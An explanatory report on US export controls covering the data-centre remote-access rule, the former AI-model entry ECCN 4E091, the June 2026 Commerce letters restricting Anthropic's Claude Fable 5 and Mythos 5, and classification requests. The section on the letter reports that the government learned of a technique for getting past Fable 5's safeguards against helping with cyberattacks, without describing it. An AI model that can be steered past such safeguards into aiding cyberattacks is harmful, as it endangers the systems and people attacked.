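A customer is covered if it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of arms-embargoed countries. The group includes China, Russia, Iran and 19 others. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. A Chinese company's Dutch subsidiary is therefore covered, but a German company's Shanghai subsidiary appears not to be.

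Law firms describe the test differently. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also includes companies merely located in these countries, or owned or controlled from there. The licence requirement, as other firms quote it, refers only to headquarters and ultimate parents. But under the note on due diligence, suppliers should ask about "direct or indirect ownership or control", and Holland & Knight think this may widen the meaning of ultimate parent. Suppliers probably have to ask more questions than the licence test itself requires.

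The words "to or for" also cover intermediaries. If a French developer rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese bank, the supplier of the chips may need a licence even though the data centre's only customer is French. According to the rule's preamble, it is enough that the French company takes part in training a model for a covered company or provides a model to one. Read literally, this might include selling access to a finished model through an API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to the model.

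Operators may have no way of finding this out, because many cloud contracts do not require customers to disclose their own customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators may have to renegotiate those contracts.

### The exception for recommender systems

Section 744.24 exempts computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese online shop can therefore still rent any number of chips to decide which products to show its visitors. The stated reason for the exemption is that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

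WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the exemption's definition, which covers tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. A system that generates new content doesn't qualify. A shop that uses chips to recommend products loses the exemption if it also uses them to write product descriptions.

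An H100 can do either job, and its ECCN and TPP stay the same when the customer switches programs. The exemption therefore depends on what the customer says it is running and how well the operator can check. Operators often avoid inspecting customers' work, partly because customers want it kept confidential.

### New tenants and the February deadline

Hardware that left the United States lawfully can need a new licence years later, because BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, even if the chips stay in the same rack with the same operator. In the Frankfurt example, the requirement takes effect on the day the operator makes the carmaker's hundred extra chips available, and the operator is responsible for the licence.

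Suppliers that ship covered items without needing a licence must tell the recipient that switching to the restricted use later will require one.

Data centres that served covered companies before the rule came out get a transition period. If they provide a "significant volume" of computing power to such companies, they must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". An application still pending on that date is not enough.

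It is unclear which prohibition such a licence would lift, and WilmerHale observe that BIS doesn't identify one. Section 744.24 applies to exports, re-exports and transfers. If the carmaker was already renting 800 chips in October 2026 and nothing has changed since, there seems to have been no new transfer to license. BIS also doesn't define "significant volume" for this purpose, though the term presumably means the same 12 million. The threat of losing future chips may persuade operators to apply anyway.

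### Licences for Southeast Asia, Brazil and the UAE

The same rule's destination requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of how the chips are used. BIS reviews applications case by case, considering US security and foreign policy, how effective the destination country's export controls are, and how well that country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries.

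To use the exemption for American-owned recipients, an exporter must report monthly on details including the parties' ultimate parents, the product, its ECCN and TPP, and the quantity, according to National Law Review.

That exemption does not apply to section 744.24. If an American cloud company in Singapore receives 2,000 H100s, its nationality exempts it from the destination requirement. But if it plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, the exporter needs a licence under the data-centre control.

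The United Arab Emirates has a separate arrangement. In July 2026, BIS moved the country from group D:4 to the more trusted group A:5 and approved its government and certain companies to receive AI chips without a licence, according to the agency's *News and Updates* (2026). Holland & Knight report that the November rule then required a licence for the UAE, except for transactions involving only preapproved parties. Without that requirement, leaving D:4 would probably have allowed unlicensed chip exports to anyone in the country, since BIS's older destination controls on chips apply to D:1, D:4 and D:5.

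BIS also said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a worse status for their countries under the EAR.

### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS calls the data-centre control "a logical extension of existing controls". It already required a licence to send an advanced chip to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world, and a company that rents the chip gets the same computing power as one that buys it. This is a good reason to want the rule, but it doesn't show that the Export Control Reform Act lets BIS make it.

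For new shipments, BIS has a fairly strong case. The licence requirement applies to a chip leaving the United States or otherwise subject to the EAR, and end-use controls have long made licences depend on what will happen after delivery. A Texas supplier that knows who will use its chips in Frankfurt can comply without anyone deciding whether renting is an export. In the 2009 opinion, BIS addressed the provider's service and didn't promise to ignore that service when licensing hardware.

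Applying the rule is harder to defend when a German operator bought its chips lawfully in 2024 and signs a Chinese tenant in 2027. The chips stay where they are, and under BIS's 2009 reasoning the operator sends the tenant no commodity, software or technology. BIS has to argue that the tenant's computing is the chips' end use, so a new tenant means a new end use. The EAR's definition of a transfer can be read that way, but this reading brings BIS close to licensing the service itself. WilmerHale therefore sees an apparent expansion of BIS's authority to services provided by non-Americans.

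BIS also claimed that some of this renting had been illegal for years. Since November 2023, section 744.23 has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. According to the preamble of the new rule, "for" always included exports on such a company's behalf, such as when the company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS advised companies that had broken this requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily.

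Read this way, the 2023 control overlaps only partly with section 744.24. A Chinese company that rents all 100 H100s in a small data centre would fall under the 2023 control because it is the main user, although its 1.6 million TPP is far below the threshold in section 744.24. If it instead rents 800 of a data centre's 20,000 chips, it exceeds that threshold and section 744.24 would apply, but the 2023 control would not, because the company uses only 4 per cent of the capacity.

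Few companies seem to have understood the 2023 rule to mean this. National Law Review objects that the rule didn't expressly mention computing services, and mocks BIS for discovering a prohibition that nobody had noticed. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments "contestable". *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) states outright that before November, American export controls did not bar data centres from providing this access. Law firms are not neutral, because they have clients who would rather not report past violations. But the 2009 opinion was public and BIS had reaffirmed it in 2014, so a company that read "for an entity" in light of both had good grounds to think that renting was allowed.

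The critics' other argument concerns the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress that would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could control remote access to technologies such as AI chips. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). It had not become law when the November rule came out, and it will lapse unless it is enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

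WilmerHale points out that BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it believed it needed the new power. This counts against the agency's position but does not settle the question, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they think they already have. A clear statute is easier to defend than an interpretation. The bill would also do more than the rule, since it would let BIS regulate remote access directly instead of through transfers of hardware. The bill's history is better evidence against the claim about 2023, because Congress would have had less of a gap to fill if the largest rentals had already been clearly prohibited.

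The rule's origins are also unusual. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over issuing it.

### Why the chip's classification no longer settles the matter

An exporter shipping H100s to Germany used to need mainly the chip's control list entry and the recipient's identity. It now also needs to know who will rent the chips, who owns those companies, how much capacity they will get and sometimes what they will do with it.

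Whether section 744.24 applies still depends on how the chips are classified. Nvidia's H20 falls just outside 3A090. A data centre could therefore rent 10,000 H20s to Chinese companies without triggering the 12 million threshold, even though their aggregate TPP would be almost 24 million. BIS could close that gap for a particular supplier with an is-informed letter.

For listed chips, however, the need for a licence depends on who rents them and how many they rent. The data-centre control requires a licence if a Chinese carmaker rents 800 of the H100s in Frankfurt, but not if it rents 700 or if a German university rents them. The chips are in 3A090.a in all three cases, so an official ruling on their ECCN would be the same each time.

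## How have AI models been classified and controlled?

In January 2025, BIS added an entry for AI models, ECCN 4E091, to the American control list, which also covers the chips used to train them. The entry was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce. BIS removed the entry in November 2026, and no company ever had to get a licence under it. When the Commerce Department restricted two models in June 2026, it sent a letter to their developer instead of using the entry. The letter also covered use of the models over the internet, which BIS had deliberately left out of the entry.

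### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The entry covered the "parameters" of AI models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Parameters here means any values learned in training, which in practice are the model's weights. The entry's ECCN contains an E, for technology, rather than a D, for software, so BIS was treating weights as technology.

In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS explained that it counted training operations because models generally improve with more of them. Developers also fix a budget of operations before training begins, so they can tell in advance whether a model will reach the threshold. BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because copies of models trained with fewer were already on servers around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones, so controlling those models would have achieved nothing.

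The licence requirement applied to every destination. BIS would have presumed approval for 18 partners, such as Germany, Japan and Taiwan, and denial everywhere else. A licence exception let companies from the partner countries receive weights without applying if they met security conditions.

A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to models trained abroad on listed chips. If a French company had trained a large enough model in Paris on H100s, it would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a Brazilian customer, and BIS would normally have refused. But the company could have let the same customer use the model through an API, because BIS imposed no new restrictions on APIs. BIS was concerned with where the weights were stored, because anyone who steals a copy can keep using the model and pass it on. It expected APIs to spread the benefits of advanced models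 while the weights stayed in secure places.

BIS also made three exclusions:

- The entry did not cover published weights. BIS judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks.
- It did not cover a model trained with fewer operations than it would take to train one as capable as the best published model. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free.
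- A company could train a published model further without bringing it under the entry, up to a limit.

Under the first two exclusions, a model's unpublished weights were listed if its training used at least 10^26 operations and at least as many as would be needed to train a model as capable as the best published one. The second condition mattered only if that number was above 10^26. In January 2025 BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so this condition probably had little effect at first. It was a way to raise the threshold automatically as published models improved.

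The limit on further training was 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of T, whichever was higher. A quarter of T was higher when T exceeded 8 × 10^25 operations.

### Working a model through the test

Suppose a developer in California trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each parameter and token:

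6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

This is just under the threshold. The developer can check the figure against its hardware records. A cluster of 25,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak 16-bit speed would take about 112 days to do this many operations.

The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions and solve problems, which takes another 1.4 × 10^25 operations. BIS's definition counted later training such as fine-tuning, so C is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is over the threshold.

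The developer could contest that total. BIS excluded "the collection and curation of the input training data" from the count. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, and training then adjusts its weights to favour those that worked. Suppose 1.1 × 10^25 of the later operations went into writing attempts. If that counts as collecting data, C drops to 9.9 × 10^25 and the model is not listed. BIS's explanation of the entry doesn't settle whether it counts.

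The developer sells access to the model but keeps the weights to itself, so the exclusion for published weights doesn't apply. Whether the model is listed therefore depends on T, which is much harder to establish. Suppose everyone agrees which published model is best, and its makers report using 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If T is 1.2 × 10^26, the Californian model is excluded because it took fewer. But suppose a more efficient laboratory could have trained an equally good model with 8 × 10^25. If T is the smaller number, the Californian model is listed. BIS observed that developers of closed models used secret methods to get more capability out of the same amount of computing, so the result would often have depended on whose methods one assumed.

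People may also disagree about which published model is best. If one model scores 90, 80 and 40 on three benchmarks and another scores 75 on all three, the second has the higher average (75 against 70) but the first has the higher median (80 against 75). When BIS explained the entry, it referred to an "aggregate" of widely used benchmarks, which could mean an average, a median or a weighted score. It used the word "average" in the procedure for classification requests.

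| Input | In the example | How well can it be established? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 400 billion | Anyone with the weights can count them |
| Operations in the main training run | 9.6 × 10^25 | The developer's records show them, but the weights do not |
| Operations in later training | 1.4 × 10^25 | The total is in the records; which operations count is disputable |
| Publication of the weights | No | Usually easy to check |
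| Best published model | A competitor's | Depends on the benchmarks and how one combines them |
| T | 8 × 10^25 or 1.2 × 10^26 | An estimate that depends on the training methods one assumes |

A laboratory can measure a finished chip's speed, but it can't work out from a model's weights how many tokens the developer used to train it. BIS would therefore have had to rely on the developer's records even for the measurable part of the test.

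BIS described the second exclusion as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but its note compared training operations rather than capability. With T at 1.2 × 10^26, a poor model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would still have been listed, even if a better model was free to download. The Californian model, at 1.1 × 10^26, would have been excluded even if it was better than every published model.

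T also determines how much further training a published model can receive before the new weights are listed. Suppose a drug company downloads a published model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train and uses another 2.5 × 10^25 to train it further on chemistry. If T is 1.2 × 10^26, the limit is 3 × 10^25 and the new weights are not listed. If T is 8 × 10^25, the limit is 2 × 10^25 and the company needs a licence to send the new weights to its own subsidiary in India, unless the licence exception applies.

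### The classification request for AI models

BIS let developers classify their own models. They could use guidance on its website, ask BIS directly, or use a technical opinion from the Department of Energy and the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models.

BIS added paragraph (f) to section 748.3 of the EAR, which deals with classification requests, so that a developer could ask BIS to confirm that a model was not in 4E091 because C was below T. An official answer would have helped most on this part of the test, since no developer could determine T from its own records. Paragraph (f) did not mention the other doubtful points, such as which operations to count, so a developer would have had to raise those in an ordinary classification request.

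The procedure in paragraph (f) was still in the text on BIS's website in July 2026, 14 months after the agency had said it would not enforce the rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, looked into this at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, the Office accepted that Commerce had only planned to rescind the rule, which remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. But it treated the decision not to enforce the rule as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress.

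The November 2026 rule ended this. It removed 4E091, as Morrison Foerster confirm, and so left paragraph (f) with nothing to confirm.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter shortly after it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did.

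The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Even 4E091 was narrower, because BIS had exempted deemed exports to the employees of American companies.

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans, within hours. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick gave no reason for the order in the letter. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a way around the safeguards that keep Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence from the government but had reviewed a demonstration of the technique. The demonstration revealed a few minor, known software flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could also find.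 Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all leading developers from releasing new models. The company did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted Congress to create a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The government considered the problem much more serious. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the weakness and Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the government had based the letter on its own evaluation of the risks.

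Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from the office of Representative Sam Liccardo, they asked whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted. They asked for answers by 26 June.

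On that day Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter instead. He had decided that there were enough safeguards for certain organisations, listed in an annex, to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards for releasing the models. Fable 5, which had a much larger audience, remained under the licence requirement.

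Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models four days later. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that he informed the company in a letter dated 30 June, 18 days after the first. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a public statement in which he referred to BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. The word "now" suggests that the government thought the risks had changed, not that it had been wrong about them.

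### The two legal grounds

The first letter was an is-informed letter, like the one that stopped Nvidia's H20 sales in 2025. BIS has often used such letters to require licences for chip exports to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the first letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

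The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, a part of the Export Control Reform Act that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence for specific exports of any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will go to military-intelligence users or uses in countries such as China and Russia.

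The two grounds may require different procedures. When BIS considers a licence application, the State, Defense and Energy Departments review it too. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler told the committee an is-informed letter doesn't need their formal approval, and that this one had not gone through an interagency review. Commerce could therefore forbid unlicensed access worldwide without consulting the departments that would have reviewed licence applications.

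Kessler's answer fits the military-intelligence ground, section 744.22(b), better than the emerging-technology ground, section 4817. The four House members argued that section 4817 requires an interagency process and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology, and they asked on what basis Commerce had skipped these steps. Kessler's general statement about how BIS sends letters doesn't answer that question. If the members read the section correctly, the letter can probably be justified only on the military-intelligence ground.

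Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government in a federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the directive cancelled, arguing partly that it exceeded Commerce's powers under the statute. Legion dropped the case before the court made any ruling. It is unclear how much a judge could have decided, because courts have only limited power to review export control decisions. The arguments about the letter have therefore come from lawyers and academics, and Commerce could still send a similar one.

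### Is a model "technology"?

Whether a model counts as technology or compiled software matters a lot for foreigners inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, or compiled software. Showing a model to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco may be an export to Canada if the model is technology, but not if it is only compiled software. The distinction matters less for weights sent abroad, since the EAR also cover software.

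The statute defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of a commodity, software or other technology. Weights fit this definition reasonably well, because they are the information a computer needs to run the model. Rozenshtein calls them the "cleanest fit" for export controls, and BIS had already classified them as technology in 4E091. The EAR's definition even includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown trace that wording back to at least 1996, so it was almost certainly not written with AI in mind.

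But Lutnick's letter named the models themselves, not their weights. According to Mayer Brown, this was the first time Commerce had treated a whole AI model as controlled technology, and the letter did not identify any item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use.

Rozenshtein, who wrote before the text of the letter was public, suggests that a model's answers might themselves be technology if they contain information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, such as equipment or software for cyberattacks. This theory would avoid most questions about weights, since the user plainly receives the answer, but it would justify much less than the letter demanded. A Canadian who asks Fable 5 to translate a lease gets no controlled technology, so Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too unreliable to separate such requests from dangerous ones. The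 government and the company disagreed on that point. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not mention individual outputs.

### Is answering a query an export?

When someone in Toronto queries a model in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and only the question and answer cross the border. Under BIS's opinions on cloud computing, this would be a service. The Remote Access Security Act, still pending in Congress, also weakens the case that Commerce already has authority over such access.

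The rules on deemed exports support the same conclusion. In 2016 BIS explained that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily "release" the technology in it, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release because it reveals nothing. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, so Harvard Law Review considers it a stretch to call the user's exchange with the model a release.

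Distillation gives Commerce one fairly good reply. A competitor can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, gaining some of the original's abilities without obtaining the weights. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If weight controls are meant to keep a model's abilities from spreading, mass querying can partly defeat them.

Harvard Law Review compares answers from an AI model to object code. An expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, with much effort, but the EAR still exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is helpful but not decisive, because BIS expressly excluded object code and has written no such exclusion for answers from an AI model.

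The stronger objection is that distillation takes a very large number of queries. The risk of distillation might justify requiring a licence for customers who send millions of queries, or for bulk access by companies that train rival models. It doesn't show that a single question from a Canadian lawyer releases the technology inside Fable 5.

Part of the letter had a much stronger legal basis. Developers sometimes keep copies of their weights in foreign data centres to serve customers there. Sending a copy to Frankfurt, for example, is an export on any reading, because an item leaves the country. Commerce could probably have required a licence for this, and for giving foreign employees direct access to the weights, without deciding whether answering a query is an export. But a letter limited to these two cases would not have stopped ordinary foreign customers from using Fable 5 through Anthropic's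 servers in the United States.

### Could the "published" exclusion apply?

Published technology and software are not subject to the EAR, so BIS can't require a licence for them by letter. Under section 734.7, publishing generally means making something available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic had a plausible argument that this exclusion applied, since hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5.

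The argument seems weak for the weights, because Anthropic never released them and no customer could pass them on, however many people used the service. BIS applied the same definition of "published" to weights in 4E091, and it regarded a model that customers could use only through an API as closed.

The exclusion for published material is a bigger problem for Commerce because it also claims that access to a model can be an export. To call a query an export, the government has to say that users receive the controlled item in some form. Users don't receive the weights, so the item would have to be something they do receive. Almost anyone could sign up for Fable 5 and receive it, so Anthropic had a better case that it was already published, although its terms of service might still have restricted what customers could do with it.

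This dilemma is less useful for Mythos 5 if fewer people had access to it. It also wouldn't protect individual answers, because a reply to one customer isn't public until somebody posts it.

Legion made a related argument that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has barred the President from restricting under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main statute behind American sanctions. But Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such limit, so Legion would first have had to persuade the court that the protection also applied under that Act.

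Once a developer has put a model's weights online for anyone to download, the exclusion is strong enough that an is-informed letter can't make further downloads require an export license. It is less clear whether BIS could stop a developer from publishing the weights. The agency wrote in 2025 that it was "not today" imposing controls on open-weight models and would keep monitoring the risks, which suggests it thought it had the power to impose them.

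### Can a rule about a few countries support a worldwide requirement?

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick used it to require a licence for a nurse in Norway.

This argument has some merit. The section refers to the risk of diversion, and diverted goods usually travel through other countries first. A Chinese intelligence officer who wanted to use Fable 5 would presumably sign up with an address in Norway or Canada, and Anthropic had no reliable way to detect this. If BIS can require a licence for chips going to Malaysia because they might end up in China, it can make a similar argument about accounts. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis to worry about foreign intelligence services.

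But BIS may use section 744.22(b) only for "specific" exports that carry an unacceptable risk. A requirement that covers every foreign person, regardless of country or use, comes close to a general control on the item, which BIS normally imposes through a published list entry. Mayer Brown know of no precedent. The Commerce Department's conduct also weakens the case. Two weeks after the first letter, it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement, along with a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees. The safeguards may have improved in the meantime, but a long-serving Anthropic engineer from Norway was probably never a likely channel to Russian military intelligence, and Commerce could have exempted such people from the start.

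Of the four arguments against the letter, the ones about access and breadth seem the strongest. Commerce could have met the breadth argument with a narrower letter, for example one limited to certain countries, to customers Anthropic had not identified, or to the cyber capabilities in question. To overcome the access argument, it probably needs new legislation, or at least a published rule in which BIS explains why using an AI model is different from using any other program in the cloud.

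### What controls on models remain

Since 19 November 2026, the American list has had no entry specifically for AI model weights. Holland & Knight point out that BIS has also removed the foreign direct product rule that went with the former entry, 4E091. A French company that trains a large model on H100s in Paris can now send the weights to Brazil without checking whether the chips make the model subject to American law.

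Unpublished weights in the United States are still subject to the EAR, as ordinary US goods are. A developer can send them to most places without a licence but needs one for embargoed destinations such as North Korea, and must still check for prohibited users and uses. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS also warned in May 2025 that a foreign company that trains a model for a Chinese-headquartered firm may be added to the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign parties, if the model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The data-centre control of November 2026 also restricts models through the hardware, since it can apply when an operator's customer uses the chips to train or supply models for companies from listed countries.

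Commerce can also send another letter. Kessler told Congress in July that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was talking about companies that don't follow the President's executive order of June 2026. Under the voluntary arrangement set up by the order, developers may show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on trusted partners who get it early. One developer had already done this on 26 June, when it released its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request and without any public sign of an export control letter. A company that declines to take part now has to consider what happened to Anthropic.

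Mayer Brown suggests a more predictable method, which is to use ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items BIS wants to control before it has settled on a permanent entry. If the government can identify the technical features of a model that concern it, BIS could publish them there, and all developers could compare their models with the same description. BIS would then have to choose those features, and the problems with T show how hard it is to define a model's abilities in terms a developer can measure.

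## How does an exporter get an official classification, and how far does it bind?

In self-classification, an American exporter compares its product with the control list, keeps a record of its reasoning and ships the product. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees the decision only if it later has a reason to look. The exporter can instead ask BIS for an official classification. According to its *FY 2023 Annual Report*, BIS closed 3,700 such requests that year, compared with nearly 38,000 licence applications.

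Exporters don't need an official classification for Nvidia's H100, which is far above the thresholds. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, a 2026 brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that the items BIS licenses regularly have a settled classification. Exporters therefore tend to request classifications for rarer or more ambiguous products, such as a new accelerator close to a threshold.

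### When self-classification isn't enough

A company that assesses its own exports is liable for its mistakes. In February 2026 BIS announced that Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, and its Korean subsidiary would pay about $252 million. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) explains that the companies had moved some assembly and testing to South Korea after BIS put a customer on the Entity List. Their compliance staff decided that this work made the machines foreign, using a "substantial transformation" test that is common in import law but doesn't appear in the EAR. BIS considered the machines American and imposed the maximum penalty allowed by law, twice the value of the transactions.

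An official classification would not have prevented this, because the staff's mistake wasn't about the ECCN. They needed to know how BIS decides whether a machine counts as American, and exporters can ask BIS that by requesting an advisory opinion.

Exporters can't classify some products entirely on their own. Companies must file a classification request for certain encryption products before using the licence exception for encryption, and an official at Fort Meade, where the National Security Agency has its headquarters, also reviews these requests. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) also limits the choice of foundries and packaging companies through its presumption about advanced logic chips.

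BIS may also classify a product for the first time during an investigation. Its licensing officers then write a "licensing determination", which establishes the item's proper classification and whether the shipment needed a licence. In fiscal year 2023 they wrote 1,476 of these for BIS's own agents and 1,935 for the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. The total of 3,411 is close to the number of classification requests they closed for exporters. BIS's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) put the technical staff doing this enforcement work at 33, for about 150 criminal investigators.

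### An accelerator's classification request

Suppose a start-up in California has designed an AI accelerator for data centres. The package contains two silicon dies, both with non-planar transistors. One is 640 square millimetres and does the arithmetic. The other is 120 square millimetres and only moves data between the first die, the memory and the network.

The chip's peak dense speed is 140 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 290 trillion at 8 bits. This gives a TPP of 2,240 or 2,320, and the higher figure counts. Since 2,320 is below 2,400, the chip is in 3A090.b only if its performance density is at least 3.2. The density depends on whether the second die is a "logic die":

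- If both dies count, the area is 760 square millimetres and the density is 3.05, so the chip is outside 3A090.
- If only the first die counts, the density is 3.63 and the chip is in 3A090.b.

The start-up believes both count, so it thinks the right entry is 3A991.p. That entry covers less powerful chips and requires a licence for far fewer destinations.

The start-up files the request through SNAP-R, the online application system of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). One request can cover up to six items, or more if BIS agrees that they are closely related. BIS expects the applicant to propose an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and justify it against the technical parameters in the entry. An applicant who can't decide has to explain which ambiguity prevented a decision. The start-up proposes 3A991.p and explains that the classification depends on the second die.

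The regulations require enough technical detail for BIS to classify the item but leave the choice of documents to the applicant. The start-up would sensibly attach:

- a datasheet with the dense speed for every number format
- a drawing with the area of each die
- the manufacturing process used for each die
- a description of the circuits on the second die

The exporter should also say that it markets the chip for data centres, because a chip with this TPP would otherwise be outside 3A090. A request that left out the second calculation might get a more favourable answer, but it would be of little use if BIS later learned what the second die does.

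BIS replies with the ECCN that describes the chip, down to the paragraph, or with EAR99 if no ECCN does. It might agree that the chip belongs in 3A991.p or decide that it belongs in 3A090.b. The reply has a tracking number, which exporters call a CCATS number after the system that issues it.

A favourable reply is strong evidence of the ECCN, since BIS is the only American agency that may issue one. BIS would find it hard to punish the start-up for using the code BIS had supplied, as long as the request described the chip accurately.

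The ruling covers only the chip in the request. If the start-up releases firmware that makes the chip 5 per cent faster, its TPP rises to 2,436 and the chip falls under 3A090.b however one measures the area. BIS can also rewrite the entry, as it did in October 2023. If BIS had ruled early that year that Nvidia's A800 was unlisted, the ruling would have been out of date by November. A ruling also does not prevent BIS from sending an is-informed letter like the one that stopped sales of the H20.

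The ruling may not help the start-up's foundry either. BIS lists the ways to overcome the presumption about advanced logic chips, and a classification obtained by the designer is not one of them. A Taiwanese foundry would apparently still have to treat the accelerator as a 3A090.a chip unless it could use one of the listed ways.

### A 14-day target and a 201-day average

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 750.2 Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions* requires the agency to answer a classification request within 14 calendar days. In fiscal year 2023, the average response took 201 days.

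The number of requests doesn't explain the delay very well. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump* gives 3,317 requests for an earlier year, so the 2023 figure was only about 12 per cent higher. The average may also hide large differences between products, since 1,100 of the requests in 2023 concerned encryption.

Licence applications took 38 days on average that year. The start-up could therefore have applied for a licence as if its chip were in 3A090.b, and probably had a decision months before BIS classified the chip. This works for a single customer whom BIS is likely to approve, but it is a poor solution for a company with many customers or with customers BIS would refuse.

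The start-up can also ship on its own classification while it waits, since the ordinary request procedure doesn't forbid it. But it has already told BIS in writing that the classification is doubtful. If BIS then chose 3A090.b, the company could hardly argue that it was unaware of the doubt.

Licensing has slowed since 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* gives an average of 60 days for licence applications in 2024 and 62 in 2025, but its main text gives no time for classifications. BIS stressed that 62 days was well below the 90-day legal benchmark and that a government shutdown had lasted 43 days. A July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) compared the 62 days with 38 in 2023. It said the Commerce Department had lost about a fifth of its staff, and cited reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely.

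These accounts can be reconciled, because BIS's average covers only applications it has processed. One that has been waiting for a year doesn't raise the average until BIS decides it. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a 2026 survey of American technology exporters by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that 33 per cent reported waits of more than 300 days for licences. Classifications have probably been delayed too, because licensing officers handle both, but the licence figures don't show by how much.

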